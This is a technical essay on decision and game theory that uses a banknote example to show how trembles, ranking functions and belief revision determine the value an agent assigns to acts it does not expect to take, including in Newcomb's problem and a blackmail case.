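| 0.1 | 0.09 | $9 | $5.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | $9 | $5.004 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | $9 | $5.000004 |

The overall payoff is (1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 9, which approaches $5 as ε shrinks to zero. The conditional value is $9 for every positive ε, so its limit is also $9. The probability used to calculate that value is a limit conditional. We find it by adding the tremble, conditioning on the act, and then letting ε shrink to zero. If we set ε to zero before conditioning, we get 0/0 again.

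An agent that compares $9 with $5 will stop intending to take the $5 note. Once it intends to take the $10 note, its trembles lead to the $5 note, which is still worth $5, so it has no reason to switch back. However small the exogenous tremble, only the intention to take the $10 note is stable, so predicting the worse choice can't lead the agent to settle on it.

An exogenous tremble also gives the right answer for the dealer who swaps in a forgery when anyone reaches for the $10 note. The dealer is ready to make the swap whether or not the agent trembles, and makes it whether the reach is deliberate or accidental. The agent would receive a forgery, so it values taking the note at zero.

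These answers depend on the tremble being exogenous. Dominiak and colleagues describe a rule that adds the same small number to every state with probability zero. In the banknote case, this rule would make "genuine" and "forged" equally likely given that the agent takes the $10 note, so the note would be worth only $5. Taking the note has positive probability in both calculations, but only the exogenous tremble preserves what the agent knows about the note.

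### What a tremble is supposed to be

Selten describes trembles as real slips, though he treats complete rationality "as a limiting case of incomplete rationality" (quoted by van Damme). A theorist who takes slips literally has to defend claims about how people or machines make mistakes. Van Damme reports doubts about whether mistakes at different moments are independent, and about whether we should expect a player to choose rationally after reaching a position that only irrational moves could have led to.

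An unexpected move may be a mistake or a deliberate attempt to influence other players, a contrast drawn in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. An unexpected move may also reveal private information. Van Damme discusses results by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showing that even a tiny chance of such information can restore equilibria that subgame perfection rules out.

We can adapt one of his examples to the original game with one kind of shop. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a price war would attract crowds and give both shops a payoff of 2, and only the rival knows whether it would. The rival might then open only if it knows that a price war would yield 2. If the rival opens, the shopkeeper infers this and starts a price war, since 2 is better than the 1 from sharing. If the rival knows that a price war would yield nothing, it stays out. The threat is now credible however small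 the chance, because the shopkeeper treats the opening as evidence of what the rival knows rather than as a mistake.

A self-predicting agent faces a similar question when it supposes that it takes the $10 note. It could suppose that it slipped, or that it had found a reason to take the note. Soares and Fallenstein's complaint about cosmic rays applies to the slip, because the agent is then valuing the note given that it has malfunctioned. That value is still right if the malfunction only moves the agent's hand, but it will be too low if the same fault would also make the agent drop the money, because the tremble is then not exogenous.

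Treating the unchosen act as a slip also changes an evidential agent's answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent intends to take both boxes, and the predictor has read that intention with 90% reliability. An unforeseen slip into taking one box is no evidence about what the predictor did, so the probability of the million stays at 0.1 and taking both boxes still has the higher expected payoff. An evidential agent that relies on exogenous slips therefore reaches the causal theorist's answer. To get the usual evidential answer, it would need slips that the predictor could foresee.

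An agent could instead randomise deliberately, for example by using a random device to take the note it doesn't favour on one morning in a hundred. This gives better grounds for independence, because the agent can choose a device that has no connection with the note. It also lets the agent correct its mistakes. An agent that wrongly values the $10 note at $1 will still take it about three or four times a year, and will gradually learn that it is worth more.

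An agent that deliberately randomises sometimes takes what it believes to be the worse option. Once it has learned that the $10 note is better, taking the $5 note on one morning in a hundred costs it an average of 5 cents a morning. That is a small loss in exchange for information, but randomising would be reckless if one of the options might be fatal. The benefit also disappears as ε shrinks to zero, because the agent learns about the $10 note only by taking it.

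The remaining possibility is that trembles are just a way of calculating. Van Damme quotes Reinhard Selten and Ulrike Leopold's observation that, to check whether a choice is optimal, we often need to examine what would follow from choices a rational agent won't make. Philosophers such as Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis evaluate such a supposition by taking the situations in which it is true and looking at the one most similar to the actual situation. On van Damme's account, perturbed games make that similarity precise.

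A theorist who takes this view does not have to claim that anyone ever slips, but must explain why one perturbed game is a better guide than another. In the banknote example, that explanation must again come from what we know about the dealer, not from taking a limit.

Trembles may not be necessary for the calculation. Van Damme writes that Kreps and Wilson had some doubts about using them to define consistency, and that Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny later showed how to express the same condition directly in terms of the game's moves and information.

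Kreps and Wilson's more intuitive explanation was that a surprised player adopts a new hypothesis about how everyone has been playing and works out its beliefs from that. They claimed that consistent beliefs could always be explained this way, but *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that some can't. Van Damme thinks this does little harm to sequential equilibrium, because the explanation was flawed anyway. It requires a player who adopts a new hypothesis about the past to keep expecting everyone to follow the old strategies in future. An agent that explains taking the $10 note by supposing it has a different policy faces the same difficulty if it still expects to follow its old policy tomorrow.

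If the trembles are only hypothetical, they never lead the agent to take the $10 note, so they can't expose a wrong estimate of its value.

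## How the answer depends on the perturbation chosen

An exogenous tremble values the $10 note at $9 because it makes the agent equally likely to slip whether the note is genuine or forged. The definition of a limit conditional doesn't require the two likelihoods to be equal. Other trembles that leave the agent just as certain of taking the $5 note can give the $10 note any value from $0 to $10.

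### Rates of error in the banknote example

Suppose the agent intends to take the $5 note but takes the $10 note by mistake with probability ε^i when it is genuine and ε^j when it is forged, where i and j are positive. Then

P(genuine and takes $10) = 0.9ε^i

P(forged and takes $10) = 0.1ε^j

V($10) = 10 × 0.9ε^i / (0.9ε^i + 0.1ε^j) = 9 / (0.9 + 0.1ε^(j − i))

The last step divides the numerator and denominator by ε^i. If i is less than j, the term containing ε approaches zero as ε shrinks, and the value approaches 9/0.9 = 10. If i is greater than j, that term grows without limit, and the value approaches zero.

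| ε | i = 1, j = 2 | i = j | i = 2, j = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $9.890 | $9 | $4.737 |
| 0.01 | $9.989 | $9 | $0.826 |
| 0.001 | $9.999 | $9 | $0.089 |
| Limit | $10 | $9 | $0 |

All three columns lead to the same unconditional probabilities. In the limit, the agent is certain of taking the $5 note, and at every stage the $10 note is genuine with probability 0.9.

Values in between come from errors that shrink at the same rate but with different constants. If the agent slips with probability aε when the note is genuine and bε when it is forged, ε cancels and

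V($10) = 9a / (0.9a + 0.1b)

We can also solve this for the ratio that produces a given value V:

b/a = 9 × (10 − V) / V

For the value to be $5, the agent must be 9 times as likely to slip when the note is forged as when it is not. For it to be $3, the value given by the Popper function with q = 0.3, the agent must be 21 times as likely. The choice between ε and 2ε, which worried Pruss in the case of infinitesimals, therefore does not affect the value only if the slip probabilities in both cases are multiplied by the same factor.

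Trembles leave the agent as much freedom as the axioms did, but they replace an unexplained 0.3 with a claim that someone can dispute. An agent that prefers the $5 note must believe that it is more than nine times as likely to accidentally grab a forgery as a genuine note. That belief would be odd without a reason, such as the dealer pushing forgeries to the front of the counter.

The limit may also not exist. If b/a keeps alternating between 1 and 21 as ε shrinks, the value alternates between $9 and $3. To get a limit, we could keep only the stages where the ratio is 1, but we could equally keep only those where it is 21.

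### What an exogenous tremble settles

Exogeneity removes this freedom. Suppose there are finitely many states S, each of which settles what act A would bring. The agent intends some other act, but takes A by mistake with probability t(S) in state S. By the ratio formula,

P(S|A) = P(S) × t(S) / [sum over states S′ of P(S′) × t(S′)]

If the tremble is exogenous, t(S) is the same positive number t in every state. It cancels, and the remaining probabilities in the denominator add up to 1, so P(S|A) = P(S). Therefore

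V(A) = sum over states S of P(S) × U(A and S)

This holds for every positive t, so the limit is the same however t shrinks. The right-hand side is the expected value of the act with the state of the world held fixed, as in Savage's theory and the causal rule.

The rates only need to become equal in the limit. For any two states with positive probability,

P(S|A) / P(S′|A) = [P(S) / P(S′)] × [t(S) / t(S′)]

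The agent's beliefs about the states therefore stay the same after conditioning exactly when every ratio of error rates t(S)/t(S′) approaches 1. Error rates of ε and ε + ε² satisfy this condition, but ε and 2ε don't.

If the perturbation is exogenous, the value of each act doesn't depend on which perturbation is chosen, but some other conditional probabilities in the limit do. For example, if there were a third note on the counter, the probability that the agent takes the $10 note, given that it takes one of the two it didn't intend to take, would depend on how often it slips towards each. An agent that compares acts one at a time doesn't need this probability.

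Game theorists get exogeneity from the way they draw games. The agent can't tell whether the $10 note is genuine, so its mistakes have the same probability either way. Milchtaich gives the general reason, which is that a player who remembers its past moves knows they are the same in all the positions it can't tell apart. The relative probabilities of those positions then depend only on chance and the other players, so the player learns nothing from its own deviation about which position it is in.

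*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* proves a similar result with causal graphs. The agent chooses a probability of at least ε for each act and knows what it has chosen. A random draw influenced only by this choice then picks the act. Evidential and causal values can differ only if the act is evidence about its own causes. Here the act's only direct cause is the choice of probabilities, which the agent already knows, so the two values are equal.

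The article also considers letting the probabilities of some acts shrink to zero. An evidential agent could then imitate causal reasoning about unchosen acts by adding a little uncertainty about what it will do. But the article leaves open how the agent would know "in what way to add this uncertainty".

The theorem fails if something else influences the draw. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses Bas van Fraassen's example involving the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other. In one common version, each gets 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In van Fraassen's example, either prisoner may fail to carry out a choice, and their slips are correlated although neither slip causes the other.

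Suppose both intend to inform, each stays silent by mistake with probability ε, and when one slips the other also slips with probability 0.9. The values as ε shrinks are

Stay silent: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Inform: 1

If the slips were independent, silence would be worth nothing in the limit. If they are correlated, a prisoner who follows evidential decision theory prefers silence, which the article considers the wrong choice. Better self-knowledge doesn't help, because the slips don't come from the prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation.

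### Slips and dispositions in Newcomb's problem

The choice of perturbation can also determine whether the answer is causal or evidential. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor reads the agent's disposition without error and the agent is certain it will take one box, so taking both has probability zero.

We could perturb the agent's action. The predictor reads a disposition to take one box and puts the million in, but with probability ε the agent then takes both boxes. The million is always there when this happens, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000.

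We could instead perturb the disposition. With probability ε the agent is disposed to take both boxes, the predictor sees this and leaves the closed box empty, and the agent does as it is disposed to do. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000. An agent that starts out certain of taking both boxes faces the same choice of perturbation:

| Agent is certain of taking | Perturbation | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
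|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Hand slips | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | Disposition differs | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Hand slips | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Disposition differs | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Perturbations modelled as slips of the hand favour taking both boxes, whatever the agent was certain of, while those modelled as changes in disposition favour taking one. The agent uses the same evidential formula in both cases.

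If both kinds of error are possible, the answer depends on their relative frequency. Suppose a fraction p of the cases in which the agent unexpectedly takes both boxes are slips of the hand and the rest are changes in disposition. Taking both is then worth $1,000 + p × $1,000,000, which exceeds the $1,000,000 from taking one box only if p is above 0.999. An agent certain of taking one box should therefore stay with that choice unless slips of the hand are more than 999 times as common as changes in disposition.

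Perturbing the disposition does badly in a blackmail problem that Soares and Fallenstein describe, so we can't choose it on the grounds that it always makes the agent richer. In the problem, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost an agent $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal has happened and predicts the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message demanding $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

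Suppose an agent receives the message and is certain it will refuse to pay. It infers that there is a scandal, so refusing costs $150 million. If it pays through a slip of the hand, there is still a scandal and it loses $250 million. If it pays because its disposition was different when the researcher read it, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million. Paying is therefore better than refusing only if the perturbation is to the agent's disposition.

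Agents that pay do much worse overall. In millions of dollars, their average losses are

Would pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Would refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

Modeling the perturbation as slips of the hand leads to the better choice in blackmail but the worse one in Newcomb's problem, at least if we judge by the agent's average wealth. According to a note added to *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, the theorem's framework can't express this kind of blackmail, which is a reason for less confidence in the general approach.

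One response is to perturb the agent's disposition but evaluate it before any message arrives. The agent then compares an average loss of $100.2 million with one of $0.6 million, so it refuses. It also still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein regard choosing whole policies this way as a promising direction.

*Predictable Exploration* considers how an agent might learn the value of a policy by trial. An agent that tries acts at random learns only what happens when it takes them unpredictably, which is a poor guide when a predictor is involved. But if the agent can foresee its own experiments, it again assigns very low probability to the acts it isn't about to try. The article therefore suggests that the agent choose its policy after only a little calculation, while it can't yet foresee which policy it will try. Others who calculate for longer can foresee the choice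 and respond to it. It is hard to find a stage early enough for others to predict the choice but late enough for the agent to choose sensibly.

### The cosmic ray

In Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray objection, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike it. Taking the best act therefore implies that the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the evidential formula may rank the inferior act higher.

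To put this in terms of the banknotes, suppose the agent takes the $10 note only if a ray strikes, and that resetting it then costs $6. For any positive probability of a ray,

V($10) = 9 − 6 = 3

The agent prefers the $5 note. Making rays more or less common doesn't change this preference, because every case in which the agent takes the $10 note still involves a ray. Soares and Fallenstein call links like this one between an action and a ray "spurious correlations".

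Experience would reinforce the error. On the rare mornings when the agent took the $10 note, it would gain $9 on average and pay $6 for a reset, so it would record the value of taking the note as about $3.

The exogenous-tremble result shows what went wrong. Whether the agent is damaged affects its final payoff, so the state should include it, and the agent takes the $10 note far more often in the damaged states. If we hold the state fixed and the probability of a ray is one in a million, the note is worth 9 − 0.000001 × 6 = $8.999994.

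We could try to repair the conditional value by adding an exogenous tremble that is independent of the rays. It has to be common enough to outnumber them:

| Probability of an exogenous tremble | Share of $10 choices due to rays | Value of the $10 note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | $9.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | $6.00 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% | $3.06 |
| Limit | 100% | $3.00 |

Letting the tremble shrink to zero, as the definition of a limit conditional requires, therefore gives the wrong answer again. An agent can avoid this by actually randomising once in a hundred mornings, or by conditioning on its random device having picked the $10 note instead of on taking the note. Either way, it still needs to know that the device is independent of everything else that matters.

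### Making costlier mistakes rarer

Game theorists have looked for general rules about which trembles to allow. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, introduced proper equilibrium, in which players make worse mistakes much less often than smaller ones. If one of a player's strategies is worse than another, given what the others do, the player must choose the worse one at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such behaviour as ε shrinks to zero. Myerson proved that at least one always exists and that every proper equilibrium is also perfect, though some perfect equilibria aren't proper.

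We can see the effect by changing the payoffs in the shop example with a bakery and a café. The rival's payoff now depends only on its own choice. The shopkeeper still can't tell which shop has opened, but would rather share the market if it's a bakery and fight if it's a café.

| | Rival | Shopkeeper shares | Shopkeeper fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival opens a bakery | 2 | 2 | 0 |
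| Rival opens a café | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The rival will stay out. In a perfect equilibrium, the shopkeeper can plan either response, depending on which trembles we assume. In a proper equilibrium, a tremble to a café is at most ε times as likely as a tremble to a bakery, because a café is worse for the rival. The shopkeeper must therefore plan to share.

Proper equilibrium is also fairly robust to how we represent a game. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) explain in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a table of strategies and payoffs is quasi-perfect in every game tree the table could describe. However, Milchtaich gives games in which even a proper equilibrium rests on an arbitrary belief.

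Myerson's rule doesn't help with the two banknotes, because it compares different mistakes. The agent can make only one mistake, taking the $10 note, and needs to know how often it would do so when the note is genuine and when it is forged. If we applied the rule separately to each case, taking a forgery would be a loss and taking a genuine $10 note would be a gain, so the agent would have to take forgeries by mistake much less often. That would make i less than j and value the note at $10, but it would require the agent's mistakes to depend on whether the note is forged, which the agent can't detect.

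### Requiring an answer to survive every perturbation

Another approach is to consider all small perturbations instead of choosing among them, as Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens did in 1986 with strategic stability. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain, a closed set of equilibria is strategically stable if every small perturbation of the game has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property.

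The answer is a set of equilibria because a single equilibrium may not survive every perturbation. In the shop example, some perturbations lead the shopkeeper to share and others to fight, so a stable set must include both plans. The rival stays out in every equilibrium in the set.

Hillas and Kohlberg discuss similar games and suggest that specifying a single plan for the player who never gets to move may be unwarranted. The first player does best to opt out under a wide range of beliefs about what the second would do, so the first player doesn't need a precise estimate.

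Kohlberg and Mertens regarded their definition as a first attempt. It allows stable sets made up of separate pieces, such as the two plans here. In an example by Faruk Gul, a stable set leads to a different outcome from the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mertens later gave stronger definitions to correct these faults.

The same demand helps with the banknotes, even if we let the agent's slips depend on whether the note is genuine. If the agent intends to take the $10 note, it takes that note with probability close to 1, so small trembles barely affect the note's value of $9. The $5 note is worth $5 however the agent comes to take it. The intention to take the $10 note therefore survives every small perturbation, while the intention to take the $5 note fails under any perturbation that gives the $10 note a value above $5.

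This works because the $5 note carries no risk. If slips can depend on the state in any way, some perturbation makes each unchosen act look as good as its best possible outcome. An intention therefore survives every perturbation only if its expected value is at least as high as the best outcome of every alternative. If we replace the $5 note with a ticket that pays $20 with probability 0.25, which is also worth $5 on average, neither intention survives every perturbation. An agent intending to take the $10 note could value the ticket at $20, and one intending to take the ticket could value the $10 note at $10.

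Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium applies a similar demand to beliefs, requiring a plan to be best under every belief that trembles can produce. Under his definition, we check the plan against only the simplest explanations of an unexpected position, and he proves that this is enough. Trembles can produce each of these explanations, and any belief that trembles produce is a weighted average of them. A plan that is best under each explanation is therefore best under every such belief.

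The shop example shows why some games have no agnostic equilibrium. The simplest explanations of an opening are that the rival opened a bakery or that it opened a café. Sharing is wrong against a café and fighting is wrong against a bakery, so no plan is best under both explanations. If the shopkeeper had reason to rule out the café, sharing would qualify. Ruling out beliefs can thus add agnostic equilibria, but it can only remove ordinary sequential ones.

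Milchtaich also defines a version whose solutions are sets of strategies, and such solutions always exist. In the shop example, one such set has the rival stay out and leaves the shopkeeper's response open.

A set can still give a precise prediction. In another of his examples, a $1 bill is equally likely to be in a blue or a yellow box. A buyer may open one box, and a seller who knows where the bill is offers to sell the buyer that information. Guessing is worth 50 cents to the buyer, so the information is worth another 50 cents. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a more general version of sequential equilibrium, allows any price from nothing to 50 cents, because the buyer may take every other price as a sign that the bill is in the blue box. Without that arbitrary belief, 50 cents is the only amount the seller can earn.

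For the banknotes, the simplest explanation of taking the $10 note is that the agent took it and nothing else changed. The probability that the note is genuine is still 0.9, so its expected value is $9. Newcomb's problem has two simplest explanations if we let the agent's disposition and the movement of its hand vary separately. Either the hand slipped or the disposition was different, and either alone is enough. An evidential agent that required its choice to be best under both explanations would have no acceptable choice, because taking both boxes is best under one and taking one box is best under the other.

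## Ranking functions and belief revision about one's own alternatives

An agent can reason about what an unchosen act would lead to without using numbers. If it firmly believes it will take the $5 note, it can suppose that it takes the $10 note and ask what else it should then believe. This is a case of what logicians call belief revision, the problem of how to change one's beliefs to accommodate something that contradicts them.

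### The AGM postulates

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory of belief revision in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the dominant theory. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all its logical consequences.

Makinson distinguishes two ways of adding a sentence A to such a set. In expansion, the agent adds A and draws all the consequences. If A contradicts its beliefs, everything follows. An agent that expands "I take only the $5 note" with "I take the $10 note" can infer that the $10 note is worth a million dollars and also that it is worth nothing. In revision, the agent first gives up enough beliefs to make room for A. The main postulates for revision are:

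- After revising by A, the agent believes A.
- If A is possible, the revised beliefs are consistent.
- If A is compatible with the agent's beliefs, revision is the same as expansion.
- If B is compatible with the agent's beliefs after it revises by A, then revising by "A and B" is the same as revising by A and adding B.

In 1988 Adam Grove showed that revisions satisfying these postulates correspond to orderings of possible worlds by plausibility. To revise by A, the agent finds the most plausible worlds in which A is true and believes whatever is true in all of them. The postulates allow any such ordering, so they don't determine which beliefs the agent gives up.

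Makinson also connects revision with conditional probability. If a two-place probability function treats every possible event as normal, we get an AGM revision by having an agent who supposes A believe everything that has probability 1 given A. When there are finitely many possibilities, every AGM revision comes from such a function. Setting the conditional probability to 1 whenever the ratio formula would divide by zero corresponds to expansion.

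Many probability functions produce the same revision. If the $10 note is genuine with probability 0.3 given that the agent takes it, the agent believes neither that it is genuine nor that it is forged, and the same is true if the probability is 0.9. The note's expected value is $3 in the first case and $9 in the second, so an AGM revision doesn't contain enough information for the agent to choose between the notes.

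### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn, who argued against assigning probabilities to one's own acts, introduced a finer measure of disbelief in 1988. A ranking function κ gives each possible world a whole number or infinity, with higher ranks for firmer disbelief. At least one world must have rank 0, meaning that the agent doesn't disbelieve it at all. A proposition's rank is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true, and the agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0.

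The conditional rank of B given A is

κ(B|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

If "the agent takes the $10 note" has rank 2 and "the agent takes the $10 note and it is forged" has rank 3, then "forged" has rank 3 − 2 = 1 given that the agent takes the note. The agent therefore believes that the note would be genuine. Conditioning works for any proposition with a finite rank, however firmly the agent disbelieves it. But if the agent treats its own choice as a logical truth and gives every other act infinite rank, conditioning on another act requires subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined, like 0/0.

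Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, treats a rank of k as a probability of roughly ε^k, as with the slip rates in the previous section. Dividing powers of ε subtracts their exponents, so the conditional rank is a difference.

For the two banknotes, 0.9 and 0.1 are both ordinary probabilities, so "genuine" and "forged" both have rank 0 if the agent takes the $5 note. We still have to choose ranks for the worlds in which it takes the $10 note:

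| | Even | Favours genuine | Favours forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, genuine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes $5, forged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes $10, genuine | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Takes $10, forged | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank of "genuine" given takes $10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank of "forged" given takes $10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Belief given takes $10 | None either way | Genuine | Forged |

The agent is equally sure of taking the $5 note in all three columns, but its conclusions about the $10 note differ between them. Assuming independence helps, as it did with infinitesimals. Two propositions are independent if the rank of both together is the sum of their ranks. Here "forged" has rank 0 and "takes the $10 note" has rank 1, so the two together must have rank 1. The same goes for "genuine", so only the "even" column satisfies independence.

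But the "even" column doesn't imply that the $10 note is worth $9, because probabilities of 0.9ε and 0.1ε have the same rank, and so do 0.3ε and 0.7ε. *A Probabilistic Approach to Default Reasoning*, by Rašković, Ognjanović and Marković, turns ranks into exact probabilities by making each rank ε times as likely as the one before and treating all the worlds within a rank as equally likely. That would make the $10 note worth exactly $5. The split within a rank doesn't matter for rules such as "birds normally fly", which the method is meant for, but it does matter when choosing between the notes.

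### Which belief to give up

Supposing one's own act raises a further difficulty, because the agent usually has reasons for believing it won't take that act. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that the agent firmly believes the $10 note is forged. It plans to inspect the note and take it only if it is genuine, so it expects to end up with the $5 note. If it supposes that it takes the $10 note, it must give up at least one of its beliefs:

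| How the agent comes to take the $10 note | Belief it gives up | Rank | The note pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note is genuine and the agent chooses well | About the payoffs | g | $10 |
| The note is forged and the agent chooses badly | That it is rational | e | $0 |
| The note is forged and the agent has a program that always takes the $10 note | About its own program | p | $0 |

The rank of taking the $10 note is the lowest of g, e and p, and the agent keeps whichever explanation has that rank. Minimal change doesn't determine which explanation to keep, since each gives up only one of the three beliefs.

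If g is 1, e is 2 and p is 3, the agent concludes that the note would be genuine if it took it. An evidential agent then values taking the note at $10 and decides to take it, although it still believes that the note is forged. It trusts its own judgement enough to treat taking the note as proof that the note is genuine. If e or p is lowest, the agent values the note at nothing and stays with the $5 note. Which of e and p is lower doesn't affect the value of this note, but it would matter in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor may have read the program.

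### Revision and update

The agent that reaches for a note it believes to be forged has treated its choice as information about the note. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revision, which is for learning about a world that stays the same, from update, which is for changes in the world. To update by A, the agent changes each world it considers possible just enough to make A true, and keeps all the results.

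Pearl illustrates the difference with wet ground during a drought. Someone who finds the ground wet may conclude that it has rained, but someone who waters it learns nothing about the weather.

Update fits the banknotes better, because picking up a note doesn't change whether it is genuine. An agent that considers "genuine" and "forged" both possible still does after the update, even with the ranks that favour "forged". An agent that believes the note is forged still believes it. But update removes the evidence that an evidential theorist wants to keep. In Newcomb's problem, it leaves the contents of the closed box as they are, which favours taking both boxes.

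Pearl uses a causal graph to determine what an act changes. In the simplest case, the rank of a world w after the agent does A is

κ(w) − κ(A | the causes of A in w)

where w is a world in which A is true. This removes whatever made the act surprising. In the example with g = 1, e = 2 and p = 3, the act's only cause in the graph is the condition of the note:

| | Rank before | Rank of taking $10 given the note's condition | Rank after |
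|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $10, genuine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes $10, forged | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After the act, the agent still believes that the note is forged, so it no longer has a reason to take it. This result holds however firmly the agent believes in its own rationality, but it requires the right graph, which Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone can draw.

An agent often needs both revision and update. In another of Pearl's examples, a robot says it is too dark, and a second robot tells it to push the light switch up. The first robot replies that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push the switch down. Learning the switch's position makes the second robot revise its belief that the switch is wired normally. It then works out what pushing the switch would do, assuming the wiring stays the same.

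### Decisions based on ranks

Pearl wanted a decision theory that needs only rough judgements. He gives outcomes utility ranks as well, so that an outcome of rank 2 is worth roughly 1/ε² and a disaster of rank −1 is worth roughly −1/ε. To evaluate an act, the agent subtracts each good outcome's rank of disbelief from its utility rank and keeps the highest result, or 0 if none is positive. The agent does the same for the bad outcomes, using the absolute values of their utility ranks, then subtracts the bad result from the good one. If the two results are equal and above 0, the verdict is "ambiguous", because the agent faces a serious chance of both great success and disaster.

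Suppose rain wouldn't be surprising on a cloudy day, and being caught in it without an umbrella has utility rank −1. Doing nothing then has rank −1 and taking an umbrella has rank 0, so you ought to take one. Pearl notes that the same calculation supports the useless advice to stop the rain, because neither the surprise ranks nor the utility ranks represent what the agent can control. He proposes adding that information to the causal graph.

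The theory gives no reason to prefer one banknote to the other. Payoffs of $0, $5 and $10 are all ordinary amounts with utility rank 0, so both acts have rank 0. Pearl intended the theory for "ought" statements, where one act is much better than the other. It implies that an agent ought to avoid a note that might be poisoned, but not that the agent ought to prefer an average of $9 to a sure $5.

### Players who suppose their own moves

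In games, other players may also revise their beliefs when someone makes an unexpected move. Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), points out that a deliberating player must consider situations that it knows will never arise, including what others would believe in them. Suppose Ann can stop a game or pass the move to Bob, who can also stop or pass the move back to her. If he passes, Ann makes a final choice:

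| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 2 |
| Ann passes, Bob stops | 1 | 1 |
| Both pass, Ann chooses high | 3 | 3 |
| Both pass, Ann chooses low | 0 | 0 |

Backward induction solves the game starting from the last move. Ann would choose high at the end, so Bob should pass, and so should Ann, which would give them 3 each. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents Robert Aumann's theorem that, in a natural class of games, players follow backward induction if their rationality is common knowledge. That means they are all rational, all know this, all know that they all know it, and so on.

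But suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stop at once. If he imagines that she has passed instead, he may give up his belief that she is rational. He would then stop unless he thought the probability that she would choose high was above 1/3. If Ann knows that he would stop, her best act is to stop at once, which gives her 2 rather than 1. Bob then never finds out that she would have chosen high.

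Aumann's theorem rules this out because his model evaluates Bob's choice using what Bob actually knows about Ann's strategy, even though that strategy never gives him a move. Stalnaker objects that players might revise their beliefs about each other after a surprise. Here the same person makes the surprising move and the final choice, whereas in Hammond's similar game the player who had to choose well at the end had not made the surprising move, so there was less reason to doubt that player's rationality.

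In *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, Samet (1993) introduces an operator for hypothetical knowledge, which describes what a player would know if the game reached a given position, and finds a condition that guarantees backward induction. Samet also formalizes the idea that theories supporting the backward-induction path assume some irrationality off that path. In *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning*, Halpern (1999) shows that ordinary counterfactuals and knowledge can express Samet's operator under some assumptions, which Samet had thought impossible.

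Another question is whether others' moves would stay the same if a player chose differently. Nash equilibrium assumes that they would. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, instead let a player believe that a change in its strategy might affect what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose both prisoners intend to stay silent, but each thinks that if it decided to inform, the other would notice with probability a and inform too. The options are worth

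Stay silent: 2

Inform: a × 1 + (1 − a) × 3 = 3 − 2a

Each prisoner therefore has no reason to inform if a is at least one half.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) goes further and assumes that, whatever a player had chosen, everyone would have known it and still acted rationally. A player who makes these assumptions never explains an unchosen act as a mistake. If the assumptions lead to a contradiction for an unchosen act, the player concludes that the act was impossible and excludes it from the comparison instead of giving it a value.

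### Programs that ask what they would otherwise do

A program can run into the same problem when its instructions refer to its own future behaviour. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, consider a sender that must transmit one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver. Every message arrives after exactly five rounds. If the sender repeats the message until it receives an acknowledgement, it sends the bit ten times. If it stops once it knows that the bit has arrived, it sends it five times. One message would be enough, so it seems natural to use this rule:

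If you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing. Otherwise, send it.

No program can follow this rule. The sender knows its own program, so if it is going to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive and should do nothing. If it is never going to send the bit, it knows that the bit won't arrive and should send it. Under the rule, the sender should therefore send the bit if and only if it never sends it. Halpern and Moses report that a draft of a book on reasoning about knowledge contained this rule for several months before anyone noticed the problem.

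In classical logic, it doesn't help for the sender to check instead whether it knows the conditional "if I do nothing now, the receiver will get the bit". A sender that is about to send knows that "I do nothing now" is false, which makes the conditional true, so by this test it should do nothing. An agent could prove that the $10 note was worthless for the same reason.

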